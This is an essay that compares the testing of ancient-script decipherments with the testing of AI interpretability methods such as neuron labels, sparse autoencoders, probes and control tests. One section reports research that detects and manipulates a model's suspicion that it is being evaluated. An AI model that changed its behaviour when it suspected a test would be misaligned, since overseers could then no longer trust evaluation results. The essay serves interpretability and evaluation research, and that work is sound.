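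Beattie also complained that nobody could tell which words Ventris had used to fix his values and which had come out afterwards. Chadwick considered this a fair objection at first sight and answered it with a puzzle. A coded English message contains two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. A solver who guesses that XYZ is GOD gets DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD without any further choices. A solver who guesses CAT gets TAC and CA, which are not English words. It makes no difference which word the solver began with, since each of the other five tests the values. Linear B has far more signs, but Chadwick could list eleven words, all plausible in context, in which every sign value occurred at least twice.

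In 1958 Beattie made the more serious charge that Ventris had seen the tripod tablet or a photograph of it before completing the decipherment. Blegen replied that the pieces were excavated in the same weeks that Ventris was writing his June note. They then stayed in a locked box until late July, and no photograph existed until 1953. Beattie next suggested that Ventris had obtained, used and destroyed a similar tablet. Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, records that Beattie never accepted the decipherment. In one of his 1959 newspaper articles, Beattie compared the affair with Piltdown Man, the fossil forgery.

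Nobody can disprove a story about a tablet that no longer exists, but it explains only one success, and there were others. In 1955 Chadwick found the missing end of a well-known Knossos tablet among damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion. The tablet has two rows of horse-like heads, and the fragment supplied the opening word of each row, *i-qo* and *o-no*. These are the Greek words for horses and asses, although critics fairly observed that the scribe had drawn the asses just like the horses. Ventris died in September 1956, so he could not have fitted his values to a tablet found at Mycenae in the winter of 1957–8. It lists women, two of whom are *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* and *te-o-do-ra*, or Alexandra and Theodora.

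The new tablets revealed more problems with the translations than with the sign values. A text about wheels showed that *wo-ka* probably meant "vehicle", a meaning Ventris and Chadwick had considered and rejected. A fragment that completed an inventory of furniture contained three new words that nobody could explain.

### Cacao and tobacco

Evidence from outside a text can test a reading even more independently than a drawing can. In 1984 archaeologists opened a fifth-century Maya tomb at Río Azul in Guatemala and found a painted pot. David Stuart, an American epigrapher, read one of the words on it as *ka-ka-w(a)*, or cacao, using a value for *ka* that goes back to Landa's list. Chemists at the Hershey chocolate company then analysed the residue in the pot and found theobromine and caffeine, a combination that in this region points to cacao.

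The chemists' results did not depend on any theory of Maya writing and could easily have contradicted Stuart. However, they confirmed only one word, and chocolate would have been a sensible guess for the contents of a fine vessel in a rich tomb. In 2012, chemists found nicotine in a small Maya flask whose text epigraphers read as "the home of his tobacco". This result was less predictable, since anyone who guessed a luxury drink would have been wrong.

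### A decipherment with conflicting results

The Isthmian script of southern Mexico survives in only a handful of texts. The longest is on a second-century stone found in a river at La Mojarra in 1986. In 1993 John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman announced that they had deciphered much of the script as an early Zoquean language, related to languages still spoken in the area. They then tested their sign values on a newly discovered column of text on the same stone, and in 1997 they reported that the column made sense. In 2003 Stephen Houston and Michael Coe applied the same values to an unpublished text on the back of a mask in a private collection. They got nonsense and concluded that the script remained undeciphered. Justeson and Kaufman have not withdrawn their reading.

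The two tests may have had different results because different people did the reading. Justeson and Kaufman themselves judged whether the new column made sense. Houston and Coe were sceptics, and as Maya specialists they may have missed a meaning that an expert in Zoquean would have seen. Both tests depended on someone's opinion of what an inscription could plausibly mean. With the tripod tablet, Blegen had not helped work out the values, and he could check the result by counting handles.

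The extra column was part of the monument that Justeson and Kaufman had used to work out their values, so it probably shared the main text's subject and vocabulary. The mask was a separate object, and since nobody knows where it was dug up, its text could even be in a different language. A failure on the mask is therefore harder to interpret than a failure on the column would have been, but a success on the mask would have been stronger evidence for the reading.

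### Scoring a label by its predictions

Like a sign value, the label of a neuron or SAE feature should allow someone who has never seen the feature to predict where it will be active in new text. In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this test in three steps. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was highly active and wrote a label. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the label, went through other passages and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared the predictions, s, with the real activations, a, using the correlation coefficient:

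ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are no help.

Given the label "medical professional" and the sentence "The nurse called the pharmacist twice", a simulator would predict high activity, say 8, at both "nurse" and "pharmacist", and 0 at the other four words. If the neuron's actual activation is 8 at "nurse" and 0 everywhere else, the label's correlation score is 0.63. So a label can be wrong about half the words it picks out and still get a respectable score. The correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 4 would have scored the same as predictions of 8.

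Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, as did labels written by people, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues treated each label as a claim that the neuron responds to everything the label describes and to nothing else. They found high error rates even among the highest-scoring labels.

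Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen and colleagues labelled millions of SAE features in 2024 and found them easier to label than neurons. They also reduced the computation the test needs. In their detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's label and a set of whole passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The model gives one yes-or-no answer per passage, while the older method requires a number for every token.

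A good detection score can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose an auditor uses a feature's label to search real conversations for moments when the model took someone for a doctor. The feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the label matches 90% of those passages and 5% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label would be right 92.5% of the time. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, it would match 90 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the auditor's results would be correct.

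### Labels that work on one collection of texts

Passages that were not used to write a label can still be too similar to the ones that were. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google found this in 2021, in the experiment where a direction's meaning seemed to depend on the collection of texts. They studied BERT, an early language model, using four collections, including Wikipedia and a large set of novels, and looked at the sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most strongly. Within one collection, these sentences often shared an obvious theme, and someone who read only those sentences could not have known that the theme would change in the next collection.

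Bolukbasi and colleagues traced part of the problem to where the sentences lie in BERT's activation space. Each collection covers only a small part of written English, and its sentences tend to occupy their own region of the space. The sentences furthest in a given direction within one region may have little in common with the furthest ones in another. The researchers found the same effect with combinations of neurons, so choosing a direction across the whole vector doesn't avoid it.

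In clinical notes, feature 48,213 might be most active on passages by doctors. In court transcripts it might respond most to expert witnesses, and on a repair forum, to people explaining how to fix a boiler. The label "medical professional" would predict the feature's activity very well on new clinical notes but fail on other text, because the feature would have something to do with speaking from expertise. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several collections of text. Scholars did the equivalent with Linear B, and the sound values they had assigned to its signs worked on tablets from Pylos, Knossos and Mycenae.

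### Predicting a fault in the training data

A verbalizer's description usually makes no numerical predictions, but people can sometimes use it to predict something they haven't yet examined. Descriptions like these led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for the half-translated training examples that probably caused Claude Opus 4.6 to switch languages. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggested that the word hadn't caused the switch. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

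The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Half-translated examples could teach a model to look for a user's hidden native language, since it could infer which language to answer in from traces of the original language in the prompt.

Like the residue in the Maya pot, the training data existed independently of the reading, and the search could have found nothing. But an engineer who saw a model answer English prompts in Russian might well have suspected mismatched training examples without any NLA. The descriptions added the more specific idea that the English prompts were translations. The find is also weaker evidence if searches based on many other NLA descriptions found nothing, because training sets are so large that a determined search will turn up evidence for some false ideas. A more direct test of the explanation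 would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and check whether it stopped switching languages.

### Predicting a change in a hidden belief

Searching the training data can't reveal whether a model suspects, during a particular conversation, that it is being tested. But researchers can predict whether its suspicion should rise or fall when they change the circumstances. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use and also tried two manipulations. Their automated grader, which decided whether a description expressed suspicion, agreed with their judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions.

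In the first manipulation, the researchers changed the model's activations. They recorded the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matched prompt without the statement. They then added the resulting vector, about a tenth the size of a typical activation, at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. The NLA's output indicated suspicion in more transcripts on all six evaluations, and in fewer when the researchers subtracted the vector instead. The six included tests of general knowledge and science on which the model's own output never expressed suspicion. The researchers also checked older transcripts from nine safety evaluations in which they had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths. Six of the nine showed almost no suspicion to begin with. On the other three, suspicion fell steadily in both the NLA's output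 and the model's own as the strength increased.

For the other manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA reported suspicion as often as with the original prompts, or less often, on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

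Each result has an explanation that doesn't involve the model's beliefs. Rewriting a prompt removes its exam-like wording, so a verbalizer that recovered the text and inferred "evaluation" from its style would also report less suspicion. Adding the vector puts information about testing into the activation that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer might report that information even if the model didn't use it. But a verbalizer that only recognised exam questions should not react to the vector, unless the vector also changed how the model worded its answers, and one that only repeated what the researchers had added should not react to the rewriting. Dismissing both results therefore requires both explanations, which makes the two results together stronger evidence than either alone.

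A harder test would use cases where the style of the text suggests one thing and the model probably believes another, such as a real student asking for help with last year's exam paper. The researchers made one such comparison by running the NLA on real users' harmful requests and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, which can look a lot like safety tests. The NLA's output mentioned suspicion in only a small share of these conversations.

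Even if the reports follow the model's suspicion, they don't measure how strong it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test. The rate also depends heavily on how many tokens they sample from each transcript. If each description had an independent 1% chance of expressing suspicion, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of transcripts, and sampling 50 would flag about 39%.

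## Would the method also find meaning where there is none?

A verbalizer that rarely reports suspicion by mistake will still flag many transcripts if researchers sample enough descriptions from each one, so a high rate of flags proves little by itself. To learn how often a method reports something by mistake, researchers run a control test, applying the same method to material where there is nothing to find. Only the difference between the two rates counts as evidence. A method that flags 90% of the real material and 88% of the control material has found almost nothing, while one that flags 40% and 5% may have found a good deal.

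The control material is hard to choose. It should match the real material in everything that could help the method succeed, except the meaning. If the two differ in some obvious way, almost any method will pass the test.

### False decipherments of Linear A

Scholars usually read Linear A aloud with the sound values of Linear B. Steele and Meißner defend this practice in *From Linear B to Linear A*, but they see why people question it. It applies later values to an older script, and nobody understands the language well enough to notice a mistake. Signs can also change their sounds when another people borrows them. The Carians of Anatolia probably took their alphabet from the Greeks, but kept the Greek sounds of only four letters.

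In 1974 David Packard tested the practice of reading Linear A with Ventris's sign values by comparing them with nine sets of values that were almost certainly false. He made the false sets by randomly exchanging the values of signs that occur about equally often. For each set, he counted the Linear A words that had parallels on the Linear B tablets from Knossos. Ventris's values produced five times as many parallels as the false sets did on average. This difference can't be due to common syllables producing more accidental matches than rare ones, because the false sets had the same advantage.

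Packard also ran a comparison in which Ventris's values should do no better than the false ones. Names from Cretan records should reappear at Knossos, but there is no reason to expect many of them in mainland Greece. Ventris's values did not match mainland names significantly better than the false sets did. This makes the Knossos result more convincing, because values that just happened to produce plausible names would have matched both lists. The test supports only the sounds, and the words remain unintelligible.

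In Douglas Young's story, a scholar used Ventris's rules to turn the names of Oxford diners into Greek gods. This was a control test, because no Mycenaean scribe wrote those names. Young added that people had also got Greek out of scraps of English and Latin, and that it was as plausible as anything Ventris and Chadwick had published. If Ventris's rules produced Greek from any text, his readings of the tablets would be worthless. But Young didn't report how many names the scholar tried or how many failed. Palaima notes that the names of five other critics and sceptics, including Beattie and Levin, don't yield gods. That is a very small sample, but anyone can check it. He also points out that the Cypriot syllabary has many of the same ambiguities, and people on Cyprus wrote Greek with it for at least 500 years. Loose spelling rules therefore don't prove that a decipherment is false.

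### The Bible code

In 1997 the journalist Michael Drosnin published *The Bible Code*, which claimed that the Hebrew Bible contains hidden predictions, including the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. To find them, a searcher starts at any letter, reads at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or every 900th letter, and looks for names.

A text of N letters contains about N²/(k − 1) of these sequences with k letters, counting both directions. A text of a million letters therefore has about 200 billion that are six letters long. If all 26 letters were equally common, about one in 309 million of those would spell a given six-letter name, so the name would appear roughly 650 times. The searcher can then look near each occurrence for a suitable word, such as "killed".

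Drosnin challenged his critics to find the assassination of a prime minister in *Moby-Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay searched the novel and found "predictions" of several assassinations, including those of Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky and Martin Luther King.

A more careful version of the claim had already passed a control test. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported in a statistics journal that the names of famous rabbis appeared in Genesis unusually close to the dates of their birth or death. They ran the same search on part of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and found no such effect.

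McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai explained in 1999 why this control was too weak. The rabbis had many titles and spellings, and somebody had to choose which to search for. With a slightly different list, which they considered no less defensible, the effect appeared in *War and Peace* and not in Genesis. This shows that the available choices were enough to produce the result, though it doesn't prove that anyone had tuned the original list to Genesis. A fair control would also have let someone choose the best list for the novel. Similarly, researchers who try 30 layers and report the best probe should also report the best of 30 layers on the control.

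### Are the Indus signs writing?

The Indus civilisation of Pakistan and north-west India left several thousand inscriptions, mostly on seals and only about five signs long. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs weren't writing but were more like religious or political emblems.

Rajesh Rao and colleagues replied in 2009 with a measurement of conditional entropy. This is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next sign b for someone who knows the current sign a:

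H = −Σ p(a, b) log₂ p(b | a)

It is zero if each sign always has the same successor, and highest if every sign is equally likely to come next. The Indus signs fell between these extremes, close to Sumerian, Old Tamil and English. DNA, proteins and two sets of artificial sequences, one completely random and the other rigidly ordered, fell outside the range of these languages.

Critics objected that real emblems don't behave like either artificial set. A source with no grammar can also have a middling conditional entropy. If four signs are equally common and occur in random order, their conditional entropy is 2 bits. If the order is still random but the signs make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the text, it falls to 1.75 bits.

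In 2014 Sproat compared writing with real non-linguistic symbol systems, including totem poles, Pictish stones and the emblems of gods on Babylonian boundary stones. Conditional entropy did not separate the writing from the other systems. A measure of how signs repeat within a text worked better, and it grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. Rao and colleagues disputed his choice of material and said they had offered entropy only as one piece of evidence. Whether the Indus signs are writing remains an open question, but the entropy result depended on what the researchers compared them with.

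### Control tasks for probes

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, while relying little on what the activation represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a task that has no meaning. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Patient" might be a preposition in every sentence, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Testing it on new sentences doesn't expose the memorising, because the same words come up again with the same labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

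| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned nonsense almost as well as grammar, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the nonsense version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

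Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its own method reached 74.5% on them, which would have made it the least selective probe, although other tests suggested otherwise. The labels are random, but they depend on the word's identity, which the activation encodes. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the labels equally well from any representation. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the property is missing. *Understanding AI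 from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similarly cautious conclusion.

High selectivity can also be misleading. If each of the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues used for their probes of users' traits were given a random label, a probe trained on those labels would learn nothing that applied to new conversations and would score at chance. The real probes would then look highly selective, even if they had detected only the revealing wording that Garg's text classifier also picked up.

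A better control leaves the suspected shortcut in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure (guessing gives 0.5). All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, and position can't account for the margins, which averaged 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

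### Networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders need a different control, because nobody chooses their labels in advance. Researchers can run the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which has never learned anything about language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

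They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several random versions. One was the network before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token). As another control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, using a new vector each time a token occurred.

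A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, the researchers showed Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked whether those tokens activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones. As with the Indus signs, the conclusion depended on the comparison. Someone who had compared the trained model only with noise would have concluded that the labels reflected what the model had learned.

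One feature from a random network shows how unreliable the labels could be. Its strongest examples were "Starkville", the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it was active on the token "Stark" in each. But the labeller described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A random network can have features like this because it still treats the same token much the same way each time. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz with most of z equal to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The features' directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an SAE can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which of these two effects matters more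 in Pythia.

The trained and random networks did differ in a way that the label scores didn't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features still responded to only one token or a few. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which hardly ever happened in the random networks.

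Most replies accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant explained that a feature for a single token is the easiest kind to label, so a random network full of them will score well. Another was unsurprised, because SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model, and their label scores did separate the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture what a trained model has learned, but that high average label scores don't prove it.

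A raw score needs a baseline, as the labelling test in *SAEBench* (2025) shows. The test is a form of detection scoring that uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. If none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always predicts the feature is inactive will be right 71% of the time.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data with methods common at the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing so many. If each of 8,000 regions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about eight will appear active even when none are.

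*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weakest false results, but not those that are far above chance and still no better than a random network would give. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against a null hypothesis, which is a specific account of how the result could arise without the claimed mechanism.

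The test itself is simple. Researchers build B null versions of the model, for example by randomising its weights B times, and run the whole analysis on each one. The p-value, which is low when the null versions rarely do as well as the real model, is:

p = (1 + number of null versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B null versions, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Packard's nine false decipherments could not have given a p below 0.1, however badly they did, although a fivefold difference is still impressive.

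The paper tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time:

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | every layer does better | no layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | large effects | only the middle layers are better |
| Location of named places (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | large effects | the final layers are clearly better |

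In the film-review test, training had not made sentiment significantly easier for this probe to find, though the later layers showed a trend in that direction. BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment. A random network scrambles the words of a review but doesn't erase them, so a probe can still learn that the scrambled version of "awful" goes with bad reviews. In the test on places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and adding the random layers reduced this to about 38%.

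Comparison with a null also doesn't show which explanation to choose when several beat it. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for one small network, and the paper recommends reporting the whole set in such cases. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for others to test.

### Tests from 2026

SAEs have since faced stricter controls. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values, or kept them close to random starting points. In others they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. On Gemma-2-2B, these handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

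| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These measures evidently can't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the controls were only partly random, since the rest of each SAE still learned from the data. Directions that had to stay "close" to their starting points could also turn by up to 37 degrees, because the rule only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

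A test on artificial data supports the more pessimistic view. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

Some measures do distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and found that about half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. With a GPT-2 that had random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels for the random network's features could still score highly.

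*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested measures of interpretability on images in which people had marked the concepts. Scores based on matching features to those concepts were much lower for an untrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) and for random activations. Another published measure gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

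Small margins should also be interpreted cautiously because the label scores are unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sampled examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels, and found that these choices account for most of the variation in scores. A trained network and its control should therefore go through exactly the same procedure.

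### Which control for which claim?

Each control removes a different explanation, so the right one depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control | If the control does as well |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned to represent this | The same network with random weights | The input and the network's design may be enough |
| The probe found this in the activation | The same probe with random or shuffled labels | The probe may have memorised the answers |
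| The verbalizer read this from the activation | The same verbalizer without that activation | The verbalizer may have guessed from the text or from habit |

Suppose a probe is used to claim that a model has inferred that the person asking about potassium is a doctor. A random network would also preserve traces of "patient" and "calcium gluconate", and a probe could learn that doctors tend to use those words. The result would suggest that the model had inferred something about the user only if the probe did better on the model than on the random network.

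A model with random weights is a poor control for a verbalizer, which has learned to read one model's activations and would probably write nonsense about any others. That nonsense would be as easy to beat as Rao's artificial sequences. Giving the verbalizer only the text is a harder test. An auditor could also swap in an activation from a similar question that contains good evidence that a nurse wrote it. If the descriptions still mention a doctor about as often, the mention is not evidence of what the model inferred.

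## Do independent readers reach the same reading?

Besides running control tests, researchers can give the same material to several readers who can't consult each other. If the method lets readers make up their interpretations, those interpretations should differ, so agreement suggests that something in the material constrains them. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the readers have in common.

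### Four sealed translations

In the 1850s many people doubted that anyone could read Akkadian, the language of Assyria and Babylon, which scribes wrote in wedge-shaped cuneiform signs. Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat, said they could. But in their system a single sign could stand for several syllables, and critics objected that the Assyrians could never have read such a script. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System* reports that one critic calculated 393,216 possible readings for the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar", which works out to about five options per sign on average.

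In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up Assyrian, sent the Royal Asiatic Society a sealed translation of a text that Rawlinson was about to publish. In his letter, included in *Comparative Translations*, the Society's account of what followed, Talbot argued that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's translation after reading it, doubters would attribute this to Rawlinson's authority. He thought agreement between translations made without any contact would be much harder to dismiss. The text, about 800 lines on a clay prism, records the wars, hunts and temples of Tiglath-Pileser I, king of Assyria around 1100 BC. Talbot thought it a good choice because it changes subject abruptly and is full of names and specific facts.

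The Society also invited Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar visiting London. Rawlinson translated the whole text, and Talbot left out only the passages he found obscure. Hincks received his copy 18 days before the deadline and finished 28 of the 54 paragraphs, while Oppert finished 21. Three examiners, none of them an expert in Semitic languages, opened the packets and compared the versions passage by passage. Horace Wilson, the Society's president, later made his own comparison.

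In one passage, the king defeats 20,000 men and their five kings. Rawlinson then describes 6,000 soldiers "who fled before my servants and accepted my yoke", while Hincks has 6,000 men "who escaped from my arrows, took upon them my yoke". In Talbot's translation, the 6,000 fled before the king's "arms", and modern scholars agree with him that the word means "weapons". Rawlinson made the same mistake elsewhere, writing that the gods gave the king their servants where Talbot wrote that they gave him their weapons. Gardner Wilkinson, an Egyptologist among the examiners, noticed that the differences were consistent in this way. Each translator kept to the same meaning for a word, even where that meaning was wrong.

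The translators agreed most closely on names and numbers. Three of them covered a list of 39 countries, and Wilson thought their versions really differed on at most three of the names. The numbers were an easier test, because the scribe had written them with special signs.

The translators disagreed more about ordinary words. In a hunting scene, Rawlinson read that the king killed ten wild buffaloes and captured four. Hincks read that he killed four elephants and captured four, and Talbot left the animal's name untranslated. In modern translations, the king kills ten elephants and captures four, so Hincks was right about the animal and Rawlinson about the number killed. Rawlinson took another paragraph to be about hunting, while Hincks and Talbot thought it was about unpaid tribute. But Rawlinson had noted that this paragraph was very difficult, and the translators had marked as doubtful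 many of the other passages where they differed most.

Torres Torres (2007), in *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, dates the Society's official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857. The examiners were more cautious in their certificate of that day. They confirmed that the versions agreed to a remarkable degree, but expressly gave no opinion on how anyone had discovered the sign values.

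### What the translators had in common

Collusion is unlikely, because Hincks had accused Rawlinson of stealing credit for his ideas and suspected him of delaying his copy of the text. But people can make the same mistake without colluding. Rawlinson had started years earlier and, according to Smithsonian magazine, had already claimed that the prism recorded campaigns, temples, hunts and tribute. Agreement on those general themes therefore proved little. Talbot also knew that the text suited the method before he proposed the test. The British Library's *Talbot*, the catalogue entry for his notebook, lists a draft of his translation from six weeks earlier.

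More importantly, the four translators had learned from the same sources. Booth (1902), in *The discovery and decipherment of the trilingual cuneiform inscriptions*, describes how Rawlinson published the Babylonian part of the Behistun inscription, a royal text carved on a cliff in Persia in three languages. Scholars could already read the Old Persian part, so they could use it to decipher the Babylonian. Wilson acknowledged that the translators agreed on names partly because they had adopted the sign values Rawlinson and Hincks proposed.

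People who share a table of sign values will share its errors. The country where the 20,000 men were defeated is Comukha in Rawlinson's version, Kummikhi in Talbot's, Qummukh in Hincks's and Dummukh in Oppert's. Assyriologists now read it as Katmuhu. All four versions have the wrong vowel and an incorrect *m* in the first syllable, but an examiner who looked only for agreement would have counted the name as a success.

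The shared table can't explain all the agreement, however, because it gave several values for many signs and the translators had to choose among them. If the system had been as loose as the critics claimed, with five equally good options for each sign, two translators would have chosen the same reading of an eight-sign name about once in 390,000 attempts. The test was therefore good evidence against the claim that the system allowed any reading at all, but much weaker evidence that each value in the table was correct.

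The translators differed where the table gave no settled value. Each used a different name for one god, calling him Vul, Yem, Iv or Ao. The modern edition, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, has Adad, so all four names were wrong. But the three who translated the opening lines all described him as a god who sends storms or floods, which fits Adad, the Assyrian storm god.

### A second solution to Linear B

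Henry Ephron tried to solve Linear B from scratch after Ventris's decipherment had already passed its test on the tripod tablet. In *Mycenaean Greek*, a paper in the journal *Minos*, Ephron describes starting in 1957 in Missoula, Montana, nearly 600 miles from the nearest classical library. He had glanced at an article by Ventris and Chadwick, thought their Greek looked like nonsense, and closed the journal.

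Ventris had worked largely from changes in word endings and from guesses at Cretan place names. Ephron used statistics and assumed that the language was Greek or something close to it. He went through a dictionary of Homer and picked words like those he expected on the tablets, restoring some sounds that Greek had later lost. This gave him about 2,500 syllables. He counted how often each syllable occurred in total and at the beginning, middle and end of words. He then did the same for the signs in an index of words from Knossos, graphed both sets of counts, and looked for matching shapes.

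For months he had been sure that a certain sign stood for *lo*, but its graph looked like the one for *ro*. When he added the Greek counts for *lo* and *ro* together, the fit was almost perfect, as it would be if the script didn't distinguish *l* from *r*. Ventris had reached the same conclusion.

Ephron also counted which signs came before and after each other. At the start of a Greek word, for example, *e* is most often followed by *u*, and this helped him find the sign for *u*. He identified about thirty signs this way before he had to look for whole words. When he compared his table with Ventris and Chadwick's, he found only one real difference. He read a sign shaped like a pig's head as *au*, which scholars now accept. He thought the evidence was too thin to assign a value to a sign that others correctly read as *mu*, so he left it blank.

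It is hard to say how independent this solution was. Ephron knew that Ventris had read the tablets as Greek, took his first clues from the Cypriot syllabary, and included in his Homeric sample some words he already suspected were on the tablets. He conceded that once Ventris had published, the only way to prove a solution independent was to produce different values, so he offered his method, which other people could repeat. He also warned against giving much weight to his agreement with Ventris on rare signs, because two people who follow the same obvious clues "would be likely to agree, right or wrong".

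### When the readers disagree

Ephron published a Greek reading of the Phaistos Disc in 1962, and others have proposed their own. No two decipherers have arrived at the same text.

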